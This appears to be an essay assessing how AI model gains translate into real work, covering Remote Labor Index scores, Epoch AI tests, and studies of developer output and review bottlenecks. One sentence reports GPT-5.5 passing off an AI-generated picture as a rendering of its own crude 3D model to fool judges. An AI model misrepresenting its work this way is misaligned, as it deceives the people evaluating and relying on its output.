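The table's launch score comes from Hills's *Researchers Find AI Agents Fail at Most Real-World Remote Work Tasks*, and the later scores from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

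| Model | Score | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.25% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

GPT-5.2 completed two more projects than GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro, which reviewers had praised warmly, completed three projects, one more than its predecessor. Both models had made clear gains on academic benchmarks. Someone who judged 2025 by this test alone would agree with Marcus.

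But the test was too hard to measure that year's progress well, because a model could go from useless to nearly acceptable without gaining a point. The early runs also gave models only an hour per project and little of the software they needed, according to Brand and Burnham.

In 2026, the gaps between models looked larger on the Remote Labor Index than on academic tests. Fable 5 was only five points ahead of GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis' index, but it completed two and a half times as many freelance projects. Part of its lead may come from a larger budget, since the Center for AI Safety allowed it $150 per project and the other new models $50. All three new models also had up to 24 hours per project and a second AI that criticised their drafts, which makes comparisons with 2025 models less fair.

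The Center also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match human decisions on earlier models. The AI judge gave Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, while the human judges gave it 8.3%. It ranked the models almost correctly but greatly exaggerated the improvement over the earlier models, which had averaged 3.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had passed off an AI-generated picture as a rendering of its crude 3D model. To notice this, a judge has to open the design file, and AI agents are still poor at using that kind of software.

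Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models of October 2026 met about two-thirds of the requirements on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that even the two models with the highest ECI scores did not reach the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Work that meets two-thirds of the requirements can save someone a lot of time, but a person still has to find and fix the rest.

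### Twice as many pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave staff a year to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. The company put no limit on what they could spend on AI tools.

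The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues measured how developers' output changed after they adopted AI, compared with coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI but kept growing with use. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026.

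The increase in pull requests does not appear to come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The gain was much larger in newer code repositories than in those from before 2022, where it was about 12% and not statistically significant. That fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on large, old projects.

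The study can't show how much of the gain came from better models, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all came out while developers were rapidly increasing their use of AI. When He and colleagues tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases.

### More code, few extra releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers one year earlier, to avoid a comparison group that included undetected AI users. The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Commits are saved sets of changes, and releases are finished versions of a program.

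| Outcome | Code completion, 2022 | Agents working alongside a developer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

With agents that work on their own included, the combined effect of all the tools was 180% more commits but only 30% more releases.

The newer tools had larger effects at every stage, which is evidence that AI improved on more than benchmarks. But agents also differ from code completion in design, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of better models. To separate the two, Demirer and colleagues looked at people who had adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Its effect on their commits fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Early users of the 2022 tool, whose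 underlying model did not change, showed no later rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the growing gains from agents came more from better models than from practice.

If they are right, critics who saw little practical improvement in the summer of 2025 had a point, at least about Claude, but were wrong by the end of the year. However, the evidence for the jump is thin, because the data end about four weeks after Opus 4.5's release and the same study found that developers' activity surges whenever they try a new tool, then partly subsides.

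The number of new apps on Apple's and Google's app stores has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Either many of the additional apps are poor, or people take time to discover good ones. The figures exclude programs that companies write for their own use, and better tools might matter more for those programs.

### Weak models, slow adoption and bottlenecks

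Small gains in finished work could mean that the models are not good enough, that few people use them well, or that something else is holding up the work. METR's first trial suggests that the models were not good enough. Its developers used the AI tools on most tasks where they were allowed to, and they did not clearly improve during their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. METR counted only the developers' own working time, so delays in other people's reviews can't explain the slowdown.

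Slow adoption is a more plausible explanation for the economy as a whole. The company that He and colleagues studied had unlimited tools and an explicit target, and it still needed ten months to double its output. Most companies had neither, so their 2025 results are weak evidence about that year's models.

Bottlenecks can hide even very large improvements. Suppose a new feature takes ten hours, four to write the code and six to plan, review, test and release it. If AI speeds up only the coding, the feature will still take at least six hours.

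| Speed of writing code | Hours per feature | Features compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 times as fast | 8 | 1.25 |
| 10 times as fast | 6.4 | 1.56 |
| 20 times as fast | 6.2 | 1.61 |

A new model that raises the speed of writing from 10 to 20 times normal increases the number of finished features by only 3%. A manager who counts features would call that a very modest improvement.

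Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between code and the human work that follows it, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. A value this far below 1 means that extra code is of little use without more human effort. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 people, 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

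At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The company coped mainly by handing reviews to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote any comments fell from 39% to 21%.

A bottleneck in review can be partly due to the quality of the model's code, since better code needs less checking. AI-written pull requests at the company took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge than others of similar size. If newer models write code that maintainers accept more often, some of that delay should disappear. Agents are also starting to take over later stages, such as preparing whole pull requests, and Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code written and software released to narrow as this continues.
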